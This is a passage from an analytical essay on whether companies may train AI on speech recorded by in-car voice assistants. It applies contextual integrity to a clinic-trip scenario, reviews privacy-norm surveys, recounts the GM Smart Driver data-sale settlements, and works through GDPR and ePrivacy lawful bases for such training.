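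Training on the driver's request looks defensible if he can easily refuse. It serves the purpose of a navigation service, because a recogniser that identifies clinic names correctly gets people to the right building with less time looking at a screen. But it also means that a supplier keeps a recording of his voice asking for a cancer clinic. Using recordings by default is harder to defend, since the supplier could presumably get much of the same benefit from drivers who had agreed.

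His friend's case is much clearer. She was talking to him in confidence, and her words have reached a company she has no dealings with. Friends confide in each other to get support, which they can do only if they trust that what they say will stay between them. If she expected the car to pass her words on, she might wait until they had parked, or say nothing, much like the patient who stays away from the doctor. Better speech recognition doesn't help the friendship. Using her remarks for training therefore fails the test, even if nobody at the supplier ever listens to them.

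Training on the boy's question doesn't fit the setting either, although a decision by his father could change that. Nissenbaum notes that a parent can give the consent that a transmission principle requires. The driver can therefore make some choices about his son's speech that he can't make about his friend's, but he didn't make one here, because he never noticed the default setting.

### Changing one condition at a time

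A company could change this arrangement in several ways, and they don't all help the same person.

- The driver opts in. Most of the objection to using his own request disappears. His son's position improves if the driver understood that the setting covered the back seat. Nothing changes for his friend.
- The supplier keeps only text. The transcript still contains the diagnosis, the school and the clinic, and deleting names would remove only some of that. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, reviewed tools that clean up what people type into chatbots, and warn that deleting listed words or names can miss what the rest of a sentence gives away.
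- The carmaker trains its own model, and no outside supplier keeps the speech. That is one less company holding it. But the carmaker may also have a record of the trip, and GM's past sale of driving data is a reason not to assume that a carmaker is the safer recipient. All three verdicts stay as they were.
- The supplier trains a general model, for use in chatbots and office software. The training no longer serves the drive, so the argument for including the driver by default collapses. If he opts in, the screen should tell him about this use specifically.

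Ganesh and colleagues explain why a general model is harder to judge than a system built for one task. Engineers can choose protections to suit a single task, but a general model helps with grammar one minute and medical questions the next. Their review covers prompts, not training data, but the same difficulty applies to training. An analyst can name the purposes of the setting in which a car's speech recogniser is used, but saying that training a general model "serves the purposes of the setting" means little, because the model has no single setting.

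None of these changes makes it acceptable to train on the friend's remarks. The company could solve the problem by asking her permission, or by having software in the car remove her speech before anything is stored. Removal would make the recording less useful for training, but paid volunteers who know who is listening could supply overlapping speech instead.

### What people say when asked

These verdicts depend on testable claims about what people expect. Researchers usually test them by showing people short descriptions of an information flow, changing one parameter at a time, and asking how acceptable each version is.

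*Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2018) measured the acceptability of 3,840 information flows involving smart-home devices. The flows combined devices with different kinds of information, recipients and conditions. The participants were 1,731 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A later survey of 1,738 participants applied contextual integrity to home voice assistants, where speech can reach the provider, outside developers and other people in the household.

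In *Who Cares?*, Frik, Zhan and colleagues surveyed 761 people in the US about smart-home situations, from the viewpoint of either the device's owner or a bystander. They included bystanders because bystanders' preferences vary and may differ from the main user's. The same reason applies equally to a car, where a survey of account holders alone would leave out the friend on the clinic trip.

The most useful results for AI training come from *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 300 American ChatGPT users each rated 30 scenarios in which someone shared that user's own ChatGPT conversations. They rated how appropriate and how concerning each scenario was. The scenarios randomly combined seven factors: who received the conversations, where the recipient was based, the purpose, the topic, whether the user had been asked or told,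 whether the conversations were anonymised, and whether identifying details had been removed.

The average rating for appropriateness was 37.6 out of 100. Safeguards made a statistically detectable difference to the ratings, but the purpose, the topic and the type of recipient (a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company) did not. Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about procedures than about who gets the data.

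That is a fair reading of which factors mattered, but the effects were small. In the scenario closest to this one, a big technology company receives the conversations to train future AI models. Adding up the study's estimates for that scenario gives a predicted rating of about 42 if the company asks for consent beforehand, anonymises the conversations and removes identifying details, and about 35 if it does none of these and doesn't tell the user. Both ratings are on the disapproving side of the scale. Telling users that their data had been collected scored about as well as asking them first, although the consent scenario said only that the company asked, not that the user agreed.

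Other answers in the same survey suggest that people do care what a company does with their conversations. Respondents rated their willingness to let chatbots use their chat history at 62.9 for more personalised answers, 46.9 for improving product recommendations, and 26.6 for making their social media posts more popular. Willingness fell as the use moved further from the chat, which is roughly what contextual integrity would predict. The scenarios may have hidden this pattern because they all began with sharing the conversations, and respondents may have objected to that whatever came next. Tran and colleagues raise a similar possibility.

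The scenarios also never explicitly included the chatbot's own developer quietly reusing its own records, so the survey gives only indirect evidence about this practice, which is the most common form of training on customers' data.

These surveys covered homes and chatbots, and a car differs from both. Passengers often have no other way to travel, can't leave mid-trip, and may not know whether the assistant is on. These differences suggest that people would tolerate reuse less in cars, but that is a guess. A carmaker could easily afford to survey people before choosing a default. Apthorpe and colleagues spent $2,800 on their survey and needed less than six hours.

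### Unsettled norms and habits that companies create

Nissenbaum's method starts from existing norms, but people have had little time to form any about talking to machines. *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons* describes the norms for digital personal assistants as "only just emerging".

For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues asked 12 disabled adults in the US what they told AI assistants about their disabilities. Participants were willing to tell an assistant more than they would tell a person when they thought of it as a listener that wouldn't judge them, but they said less when they thought of the company storing their words. The paper also cites a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents would rather have an AI than a person read them sensitive documents, provided that it kept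 no images and passed none on. If a technology company would receive the images, only 17% of disabled respondents still preferred the AI.

Nissenbaum has answered part of this objection. When she presented the theory, she found that many new practices had no sensible predecessor to compare them with. She now accepts that an analyst can map the five parameters and go straight to the evaluation. That is probably the right way to assess the driver's request. What his friend says about her illness doesn't pose this problem, because norms about repeating such things are much older than voice assistants.

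More worryingly, norms may come to match what companies want. All six US developers in the study described by Stanford HAI already train on customers' chats by default. In ten years, drivers may assume that their cars do the same. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, argue that a theory based on norms can't detect violations in practices that have become normal. Their example is people who spent years posting photos and videos online, as was normal, before generative models could turn that material into fake pornography.

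Diamantis expects courts to speed this up. A company that loses a privacy case to a consumer can bring back the practice in a modified form, but if the company wins, the practice continues, people get used to it, and judges assess the next case with it as part of the background.

Nissenbaum initially favours existing norms because she presumes that they reflect a compromise between many interests. She concedes that critics may call this naive, since many conventions benefit powerful people, but answers that evaluation can expose bad norms as well as bad innovations. That seems right in principle, but it works only if someone carries out the evaluation. Under Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's procedure, an analyst stops once a flow is found to conform to existing norms. If training on recordings by default became normal, it would therefore pass without anyone examining its harms or purposes.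 Anyone judging a voice assistant should examine these (steps 7 and 8) even when the flow conforms to existing norms (step 5).

Diamantis also objects that the theory gives judges too much freedom. They must choose a comparable setting and then weigh values such as liberty, efficiency and security without a ranking of them. He quotes the sociologist James Rule, who doubts that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusion from the same facts. Nissenbaum already expected interested parties to compete over what "context" meant when she wrote *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, after the Obama White House published its Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012.

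A carmaker's lawyer could compare the car's assistant to a customer service line, where callers often hear that the company may record them for training. The driver's lawyer could compare it to a satnav, which nobody expects to keep a recording of its owner. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions about using his request. Neither supports using his friend's remarks, because she didn't contact the company as a caller would. So the objection is serious in the driver's case but has very little force in hers.

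Sound raises a further difficulty because an analyst has to say what type of information is flowing. Nissenbaum acknowledges that raw signals such as mouse clicks or bare GPS coordinates seem to have no meaning until someone interprets them, so privacy norms don't attach to them. The same is partly true of a recording. The friend's diagnosis is plainly health information, but the pitch and pace of her voice had no obvious type when she spoke. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues, 2026) cites the media scholar Joseph Turow in reporting that many scientists believe a voice can reveal potential illnesses. "Audio" is therefore too vague an entry for the table, and the company should list what it intends to infer from the sound and what it has ruled out.

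Gajavalli and colleagues would start from harms instead and ask what could go wrong for this person if someone used this data. For the friend, the obvious harm is that her employer could find out. That question is worth asking alongside Nissenbaum's, and it fits easily into step 7. But if it were the only question, she would have to show that harm was likely, when she might reasonably object to a stranger hearing about her biopsy even if no harm followed.

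### If privacy means control

An older view of privacy would make it unnecessary to judge whether a use fits its setting. The legal philosopher Charles Fried, quoted by Shmatikov in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves". If that is right, a company may train AI on recorded conversations, whatever the purpose of the setting, as long as it asks and the person understands and freely agrees.

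A consent-based theory has the advantage of treating people as the judges of their own interests, which differ. One driver would gladly donate his recordings to improve recognition of his accent, while another would hate the idea. The theory also gives clearer answers than contextual integrity. Diamantis, who doesn't endorse any rival theory, points out that an undisclosed use is a clear violation under a consent-based theory, while contextual integrity leaves room to argue that the use served some other value.

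A valid opt-in is hard to get. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer privacy policies can't fix the basic flaw in notice and consent, which is the assumption that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Cuadra and colleagues interviewed five older adults who were becoming experienced users of voice assistants, and found that they didn't know who could access their data and struggled to tell built-in features from outside apps. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but most drivers would probably do no better, because the carmaker, speech supplier and model supplier may all be different companies.

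Even informed consent may not cover later uses of the information. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, discuss a user who has switched on a chatbot's memory and told it about a medical problem while seeking health advice. If the chatbot uses this while drafting an email to a colleague, they argue, the information has moved into a setting with different norms, even though the user opted in. In their view, the legal rule of purpose limitation addresses only part of this problem. They also describe chains in which every step is lawful and the harm appears only at the end, as when something told in confidence passes from a friend to a dinner guest to an employer. A company that checks only its own step would miss this harm.

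Someone who holds the control view can reply that this user consented to too little, and that a better opt-in would have named the other uses. That reply is fairly convincing for the driver's own request. If he read a two-sentence notice on the screen that the supplier would keep his requests and train a general chatbot on them, and he agreed when he could have refused without losing navigation, it would seem paternalistic to overrule him because chatbots don't serve the purposes of driving. Contextual integrity is more useful here for deciding what the notice must include and what the default should be for the many drivers who never read it.

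Both views lead to the same conclusion about his friend. If privacy is control over information about oneself, then control over information about her diagnosis is hers, and he can't give it up for her by tapping "accept" on his own account.

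## What the driving-data cases show about reuse

Carmakers have already used customers' data in ways the customers didn't expect, and the authorities have settled cases over it. Those cases concern driving data, not speech. Driving data includes location, speed, braking and similar records sent from a car to its maker. The main case involves Smart Driver, a General Motors feature that gave people feedback on their driving. GM sold the records to companies that rated drivers for insurers. It settled without admitting wrongdoing, so much of the account below comes from complaints that no court has tested at trial.

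### From the dealership to the insurer

According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, customers usually enrolled at the dealership, through three screens. The first asked them to accept the terms of GM's OnStar service. Anyone who tried to decline saw a warning that this would deactivate all services, including automatic crash response. The second offered Smart Driver together with unrelated alerts, such as for low tyre pressure, and had a single "I Accept" button for both. The third, which customers could take home as a printout, summarised their choices but listed only the alerts, not Smart Driver.

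GM told dealers to describe the feature, incorrectly, as one of several vehicle health notifications. Oregon also says in its complaint that GM told 370,000 enrolled drivers they were not signed up (Constantin, 2026, *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data*).

Once a driver enrolled, software in the car recorded hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds above 80 miles per hour and seatbelt use. It attached the time, the location and the vehicle identification number (VIN), and sent everything to GM when the trip ended. A second program collected the precise location of millions of OnStar cars every three seconds. The FTC found that one customer's records were detailed enough to trace the car circling a hospital parking garage. On the clinic trip, such records would have shown that the driver went to a cancer clinic even if nobody in the car had spoken.

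GM sold Smart Driver records to Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, consumer reporting agencies that compile reports on people for businesses such as insurers. The authorities disagree about when the sales began. The FTC dates the Verisk contract to December 2016 and the LexisNexis contract to August 2019. Oregon dates the first sales to 2015, and California dates the sale of its residents' data to 2020. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) estimates that GM earned about $20 million nationwide from the two companies. LexisNexis also received people's parking locations, although it never used locations in its ratings. Verisk's contract barred GM from sending it such data.

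The reports typically covered six months of driving, and those from LexisNexis gave the date and time of every event. Some insurers used the reports to raise premiums or to refuse or cancel cover. Many drivers first learned of the reports when their insurer sent a notice explaining its decision. In California, where insurers may not use driving data to set rates, investigators found that insurers hadn't ordered reports on drivers.

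The New York Times first reported the data sharing on 11 March 2024. GM ended its agreements with both companies that month and announced that the sharing had stopped on 20 March. It kept sending driving events to Jacobs Engineering, a consulting firm that licensed its data, until 5 April. GM shut Smart Driver down on 26 June.

California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, had come close to finding the sales earlier. In 2023 it began investigating connected cars and asked GM how it used and disclosed driving and location data. The agency also approached other carmakers, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). GM's reply mentioned emergency responders and third parties chosen by the customer, but not Verisk or LexisNexis. A carmaker's written answer can therefore be incomplete evidence of where its data goes, even when the question is direct.

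### Three outcomes

The FTC proposed its order in January 2025 and announced the final version on 14 January 2026. For five years, GM may not disclose the covered data to consumer reporting agencies, even if a driver agrees. For 20 years, it must get consent before collecting, using or disclosing that data, with some exceptions.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines consent strictly. GM must explain what data it collects, why, and who receives it, in a notice separate from its terms and privacy policy. Each unrelated feature needs its own consent, which rules out a screen like the second one. GM also may not degrade a service because someone refuses, unless the service technically needs the data.

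GM paid nothing under this order. In its replies to public comments, *In the Matter of General Motors LLC et al* (2026), the FTC explained to one commenter that the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* had removed the possibility of monetary relief in such a case. GM could face civil penalties if it breaks the order, and the FTC put the maximum at $51,744 per violation when it announced the case.

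Two trade associations, one for insurers and one for the consumer data industry, objected that the five-year ban would hurt drivers who want a discount for careful driving. The FTC answered that those drivers can still send their data directly to an insurer through a phone app or a device in the car. That seems a good answer because the driver then knows who is getting the data and why.

California filed its case on 8 May 2026, and a judge signed the agreed judgment on 12 May. GM must pay $12.75 million, which the Attorney General described as the largest penalty so far under the state's consumer privacy law. He also called it the state's first case to enforce data minimisation, the rule that a company may collect, use and keep only the data its stated purpose needs. GM appears to have kept all its driving data since 2016, long after OnStar had any use for it. Under California's theory, keeping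 the data that long was a violation whether or not GM sold it.

The judgment is weaker than the FTC's order in some respects. Its consent rules last five years, and its ban on supplying data to consumer reporting agencies applies only "absent consent". However, GM must assess its disclosures of driving data and send the state four reports on the results.

The largest settlement came on 29 October 2026, when the attorneys general of 35 states and the District of Columbia announced that GM would pay $220 million. GM must also get drivers' express consent before collecting or sharing their driving and location data. The total in the title of Walford (2026), *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data*, also includes California's penalty.

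That is more than ten times what GM reportedly earned from Verisk and LexisNexis. The states' claims covered nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*, so their settlement is about $21 a driver. Payments of this size should discourage a company that expects to get caught, but GM had been selling the data for years before the public found out.

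### Whether the orders reach voice recordings and AI training

Neither the FTC's order nor the Napa Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) includes voice recordings or transcripts in its definition of covered data, which matters to anyone relying on these outcomes to protect speech. The FTC's order covers precise location and, if GM can link them to a person, certain events: hard braking, acceleration and cornering, high speed, seatbelt use, late-night driving, and the radio station or content someone listened to. The court's definition is similar but leaves out cornering and radio.

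AI training isn't mentioned either, but it fits easily into one of the exceptions. According to California's announcement, GM may keep old data for "certain limited internal uses". In the judgment, these include research and efforts to "develop products, services, or technology", and training a model is an ordinary way to develop a product. The FTC's order contains the same exception, and both documents apply it to new data too, so GM doesn't need consent to collect or use driving data for these purposes.

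For the clinic trip, the FTC's order and the California judgment give the following results. Other laws may still forbid a use that these two allow.

| Record from the trip | Covered data? | Would GM need consent to train its own model on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The car's coordinates at the clinic | Yes | No, if the training counts as product development |
| Hard braking on the way | Yes | No, on the same condition |
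| Audio of the driver, his friend and his son | No | The consent rules don't apply |
| Transcript naming the clinic | Probably not | The consent rules probably don't apply |

It is slightly harder to tell whether the FTC's definition covers the transcript. The definition includes any data that reveals a vehicle's precise location, but a request for directions reveals where the driver wants to go, which isn't quite the same. The definition would cover coordinates stored alongside the transcript.

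The exception excludes marketing, and it lets GM give outside companies only de-identified data for product development. Under the FTC's order, data linked to a VIN doesn't count as de-identified. However, the order doesn't treat a supplier as an outside company if it works only on GM's instructions and uses the data only for the contracted service. A contractor could therefore use identifiable driving data to train a model for GM, but not to train its own. This distinction is sensible, and a carmaker could include it in its contracts for speech data.

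One member of the public asked the FTC for narrower exemptions and more explicit data minimisation. The FTC replied that it had been mindful of "the critical importance of ensuring safe operation of vehicles". Safety is a good reason to let GM investigate faulty brakes without asking every owner, but it doesn't explain an exception wide enough to cover a new subscription service.

Two other parts of the FTC's order do cover speech, because they aren't limited to the listed data. GM may not misrepresent how far it collects, uses, discloses or deletes any information that comes from a vehicle and can be linked to a consumer. If GM told customers that it deleted their recordings after each request but kept them for training, it would violate the order.

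The other provision covers people who decline or leave OnStar. GM must let them turn off all of its remote data collection. It may still respond to requests made from inside the car, but it may use the resulting data only to respond. A privacy-minded driver would want almost exactly this rule for a voice assistant, but it applies only to drivers without OnStar. It also binds GM, not Google, so it wouldn't stop Google from using requests made to Gemini.

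### What cars send now, and Ford's promise

The GM cases concern a programme that ended in 2024. More recently, Northeastern University and Consumer Reports studied the data traffic of 21 vehicles and 30 companion apps, which carmakers offer for tasks such as locking or finding a car by phone. Consumer Reports' *Your Car Is Sharing Data With Big Tech Companies, Study Finds*, from September 2026, lists locations, VINs and other identifiers among the data that cars sent to large technology companies. A VIN lets a recipient connect records from different trips and sources to one car, and usually to one household.

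Traffic studies are good at showing who receives data directly from a car. They can't by themselves show what the recipient does with it, since a technology company might be storing the data for the carmaker or using it for its own products. They also miss transfers between companies' servers. GM's cars sent their records to GM, which then passed them on, so someone watching a car's traffic in 2022 would have seen nothing going to LexisNexis.Nor would they see a carmaker pass recorded speech from its servers to a model supplier.

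Ford responded to the scrutiny on 2 November 2026, four days after the states announced their settlement with GM. Under its Privacy Promise, Ford will not sell customers' driving data to data brokers or insurance companies (Gil, 2026, *Ford Promises Not to Sell Your Driving Data*). Customers can refuse to share any connected-vehicle data, but then lose internet connectivity, Ford's BlueCruise hands-free driving system and the ability to locate the vehicle in the app. These controls had existed for years, and Ford says it wants to make them easier to understand.

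The promise would have prevented what GM did with Smart Driver. It doesn't settle whether Ford may train AI on what people say to an assistant, because training in-house involves no sale and speech isn't information about how someone drives. A driver who objects only to training could refuse all data sharing, but he would lose hands-free driving and presumably any voice assistant that depends on the car's own connection. In Ford's survey of just over 1,000 US consumers, 56% valued privacy but were willing to share some data in return for certain features. A separate choice for each use of their data would serve those people better.

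### Lessons that carry over to speech

The lesson about enrolment applies to voice assistants almost unchanged. Smart Driver customers did press a button to enrol, but they were told very little about what they were agreeing to. The same can happen on an assistant's setup screen if one tap both turns the assistant on and allows training. The FTC's remedy would work equally well here, with a carmaker asking for permission to answer requests, asking separately for permission to train, and naming the recipients. GM now has to meet this standard for some uses of a car's location, but its privacy statement describes no separate switch for using assistant transcripts in product development.

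Companies also tend to find new uses for data they keep. GM first ran its three-second location program on a limited number of cars for internal purposes. By 2018, GM was referring to "data monetization" as the main purpose in its own privacy assessments. A contract with a buyer required GM to expand the program from around 500,000 cars to about nine million, so the commercial use determined how much data GM collected.

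Recorded speech could be reused in the same way. A company that keeps recordings to fix faults may later want them to train a general model, and may then have a reason to record more. A promise that recordings will stay in-house is worth much more if it comes with a deletion date, because the company can't reuse recordings it has deleted.

Customers also had no practical way to learn who received their data. Wejo, a British data company, and later Jacobs licensed GM's location data to other companies, which used it for purposes including outdoor advertising analytics and choosing sites for shops. GM knew of and approved each of these companies but didn't tell customers. Carmakers also share speech with suppliers, as Kia and Hyundai have done with Cerence. GM evidently could have listed every recipient, so a carmaker that says it can't should have to explain why.

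The GM case also gives a reason to put less weight on written policies. GM's 2019 privacy policy required the company to use data in ways consistent with the context of its collection, keep it no longer than necessary, and carry out risk assessments. When California's investigators asked for an assessment of the original decision to sell data to Verisk and LexisNexis, GM couldn't produce one. A dated assessment that discusses training on speech would be much better evidence than a policy requiring such assessments.

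A defender of AI training could object that GM's real offence was deception. GM sold data while denying that it did, and the buyers' products cost some customers money, whereas a company that openly trains AI on speech would do neither. The objection has some merit, because all three cases involved deception and nobody knows how they would have ended without it.

But California also argued that the reuse would probably have been unlawful even if GM had disclosed it, because rating drivers for insurers had nothing to do with providing OnStar. Its complaint cites an example from a state regulation, in which a company collects data to provide cloud storage and then uses it to develop an unrelated facial recognition service. Training a general chatbot on requests for directions looks a lot like that example, but using them to help the car's own assistant understand directions better does not.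 The parties settled before a court ruled on the argument, so it shows how California's enforcers read the law, and a judge might read it differently.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike selling driving data, training AI doesn't require anyone outside the company to receive the data. The authorities' main remedy was to cut off certain buyers, which wouldn't stop a carmaker from training its own model. Keeping speech in-house means that no insurer gets a file about the driver and fewer companies can lose the recordings in a breach. But it doesn't settle whether the company should have used the speech at all, and a product built on the resulting model may go to millions of people. Rules for speech therefore need to restrict how companies use it as well as who receives it.

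Harm to one person is also much harder to trace when recordings are used for training. A Smart Driver customer could get a notice from an insurer, request a report, and find hundreds of entries about their driving. Complaints from such customers helped to expose the programme. Nobody will notify the driver on the clinic trip that his request changed a speech recogniser, and in most cases one recording will have a tiny effect on a model. A model that reproduces parts of its training data is a different problem. A regulator who waits for complaints about training may never get any, so inspecting the company's training records is a more realistic way to find misuse.

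This difference matters more for detecting a use than for deciding whether it is acceptable. California won its penalty even though its investigators had found no effect on Californians' premiums. The FTC would probably have more trouble, because under its test a practice is unfair only if it causes consumers substantial injury that its benefits don't outweigh. Higher premiums are easy to count as an injury, but a company's learning from someone's voice is not, and a better speech recogniser is a clear benefit.

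Training AI on drivers' speech is not as bad as what Verisk and LexisNexis did with driving records. They used the records to judge the people who produced them, and a bad score could cost those people money. A company training on speech usually has no reason to single anyone out, and the drivers may get a better assistant in return, which counts in favour of training.

Data is harder to remove after training than after a sale. Both the FTC and California ordered GM to delete much of its old data, and GM has to ask the companies that received it to do the same. Once LexisNexis deletes a report, insurers can no longer order it. Deleting a recording doesn't undo training that has already used it, and neither the FTC's order nor the California judgment requires GM to delete models it has already trained on driving data. For speech, a company has to settle whether it has permission before training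 starts.

Finally, recording speech affects many more people who never enrolled. Smart Driver had a milder version of this problem, because anyone who borrowed the car produced records under the owner's VIN. But those records described how the car moved, not what people in it said. Better enrolment screens would have solved most of the problem with Smart Driver, but they can't do so for an assistant that also records passengers. The California judgment protects driving events only if GM can link them to someone with an OnStar account. If a carmaker copied that definition into its rules for speech, only the driver, and not his friend, would have a say over the recording from the clinic trip.

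## Finding a lawful basis under European data protection law

California argued that GM's reuse of driving data would probably have been unlawful even if GM had disclosed it. That argument is easier to make in Europe, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans any use of personal data without a lawful basis. If the clinic trip had taken place in Germany, a company that wanted to train AI on the recording would first have to work out who is responsible for the recording, whether the company may take speech from the car to train AI, which lawful basis covers training, and whether training fits the original purpose. It would also have to deal with the health information and inform the passengers.

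The most detailed guidance is *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. It treats answering requests and improving the assistant as separate purposes. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, but the guidelines come from the regulators who would handle a complaint.

### Why household use doesn't protect the provider

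The GDPR doesn't apply to people acting for purely personal or household reasons, so a driver can ask for directions in front of a friend without giving the friend a privacy notice. Only individuals can use this exemption, so it doesn't cover a carmaker, even for a private conversation in a private car. Under recital 18, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for processing personal data for household activities, and a firm that runs a voice assistant fits that description.

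### Controllers and processors

A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. One company can be both, because the role depends on the use. The EDPB gives the example of a bank whose customers manage their accounts through a voice assistant. The assistant's designer is the bank's processor when it handles customers' requests, but becomes a controller if it uses the same data to improve its own speech recognition.

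The roles in a car depend on what the speech supplier does:

- If the supplier only answers requests for the carmaker, the carmaker is the controller and the supplier is its processor.
- If the supplier also trains the carmaker's assistant, on the carmaker's instructions and for no other use, the roles stay the same. The carmaker needs a legal ground for the training.
- If the supplier trains a general model that it sells elsewhere, it is a controller for that training and needs its own ground. The carmaker also needs one for passing on the recordings.
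- If the two companies plan a shared model together and pool recordings for it, they are joint controllers and must agree who handles which duties.

A model supplier is probably a controller from the start if its own privacy notice covers the conversations, as with Gemini in GM's cars or Grok in Tesla's. Calling a supplier a processor in the contract doesn't make it one. An auditor should check whether any clause lets the supplier use recordings for "product improvement", and whether that includes improving the supplier's own products.

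### Consent to take speech from the car

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law best known for cookie banners, requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads information from it. The only exceptions are for transmitting a communication and for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested.

In the EDPB's view, sending the driver's words to a server to answer him falls under the second exception, but companies need consent "for any purpose other than executing users' request". They must also be able to attribute that consent to a specific user, so they should process the speech of unregistered users only to carry out those users' requests, and the driver's friend and son made none. Recordings from false activations are unlikely to fit either exception.

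A company's best argument against needing consent for training is that the recording left the car lawfully, to answer the driver, and that training uses only the copy on its server. The argument has some merit, since Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive is about access to the device. But if it were right, a company could avoid asking for consent by keeping whatever it had collected for another reason.

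The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) allow a company to use data obtained from a car under Article 5(3) for a new purpose only with new consent or under a specific law, even if it first obtained the data under an exception. They also rule out relying on the GDPR's compatibility test. If a court agreed, training without consent would be unlawful. The remaining questions still matter because a company may contest this reading, and even a company with consent has to answer some of them.

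The ePrivacy Directive might apply differently to assistants that process speech inside the car. The EDPB noted in 2021 that it would have to reassess how the directive applies to assistants that work locally. But if the car answered a request itself and uploaded the recording only for training, the company would find it harder to argue that the upload was necessary for the service.

### Which ground covers training

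Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal grounds, of which three are plausible here: contract, consent and legitimate interests.

Performance of a contract covers answering the driver, because that is the service he signed up for, but it doesn't generally cover training. The EDPB describes a user who has to repeat a command three times, after which reviewers correct the transcripts and the company adds them to its training data. The training may well help the user later, but the assistant already worked well enough to fulfil the contract when he got it. A clause in the terms about improving the service doesn't change that.

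The EDPB generally prefers consent as the lawful basis for voice assistants. Consent has to be specific, so the company should offer separate choices for separate purposes, such as human review and voice identification. Accepting the assistant's terms wouldn't be enough. If the driver opted in to training on a separate screen where he could also refuse, his consent would probably cover his own request. His friend would have to consent for herself. His son, at 12, is too young to give this kind of consent online in any EU country, so a parent would have to give it.

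If the driver withdraws his consent, the company can't use his recordings for further training and must delete them unless another lawful purpose justifies keeping them. According to the EDPB, the company doesn't have to delete a model it has already trained, but it must reduce the risk that the model reveals his data.

A company that doesn't want to ask for consent will usually rely on legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. This ground is attractive because it covers people who neither gave nor refused consent.

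### The legitimate-interests test

A company that relies on legitimate interests has to pass all three steps of the test. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November, the company should assess and document each step before it uses the data. A dated assessment is therefore one of the first documents an auditor should request. GM couldn't produce one for its sale of driving data.

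1. The company must have a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly stated and real at present.
2. It must need the personal data. If it could reasonably achieve the same thing just as effectively in a less intrusive way, it fails.
3. The interests and rights of the people recorded must not override the company's interest. This depends on how the use affects them, what they can reasonably expect, and what protections the company adds.

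The first step, identifying a legitimate interest, is easy. In Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the EDPB (2024) accepts that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest. The company must describe that interest more specifically than "improving our services"; "making fewer errors with place names at motorway speed" would be specific enough.

The second step is harder than companies may expect. According to the EDPB's opinion, regulators should look at how much personal data the company uses and whether that amount is proportionate. For the clinic trip, the company could remove the passengers' speech in the car, pay volunteers to hold overlapping conversations, or use artificial voices. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, suggest considering synthetic data before collecting real data. The company can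 argue, probably correctly, that artificial speech lacks the errors and interruptions of real drivers' speech, but it should have test results showing how much accuracy it would lose by using it.

The company's argument at the third step is strongest for the driver's own request. The company could remove his account details, delete the audio after a few months, and use the recording only for speech recognition in cars. Nobody would make a decision about him, and drivers with unfamiliar accents would get a system that recognises their speech. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, a law firm's summary of Opinion 28/2024, lists pseudonymisation and an unconditional opt-out from the outset among the measures that could help. The company would have a respectable argument if it offered both.

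One argument against relying on legitimate interests is that users may not expect their recordings to be used for training. The EDPB writes that, from a user's point of view, the purpose of processing their voice is clearly to interpret the query and respond. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which concerned Facebook's collection of data from other services, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could override users' interests given the scale of that collection, particularly if the user was a child. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook was building detailed profiles of people, which a speech recogniser doesn't need. But the judgment makes it risky to assume that improving a product is a sufficient justification.

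The company has almost no case for using the friend's words. She had no reason to expect a supplier to keep an account of her biopsy, and an opt-out is useless to someone who doesn't know about the recording. The case for using the son's words is nearly as weak, because Article 6(1)(f) gives particular weight to children's interests. The company might be able to justify using the driver's request if it trains only the car's recogniser. Its case looks much weaker for a general chatbot, because it would struggle to explain why it needs requests for directions.

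### Is training compatible with the first purpose?

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR contains the rule of purpose limitation, under which a company may not reuse data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Article 6(4) gives five factors for judging this when the new use doesn't rest on consent or a specific law. Assuming that the ePrivacy rules leave room for the test, the arguments about the clinic trip are roughly these:

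| Factor | Best case for the company | Best case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Training improves the same recogniser that has to understand the clinic's name | The request ended when the car arrived, and a general chatbot has nothing to do with navigation |
| Context and relationship | The driver is a customer and knows that software improves through updates | His friend has no relationship with the company and was confiding in him |
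| Nature of the data | Most requests are routine, and the company could exclude medical destinations | The recording contains a diagnosis and a child's school |
| Consequences | One recording has a tiny effect on a model, and nobody judges the driver by it | A reviewer, a breach or the model itself could reveal the diagnosis |
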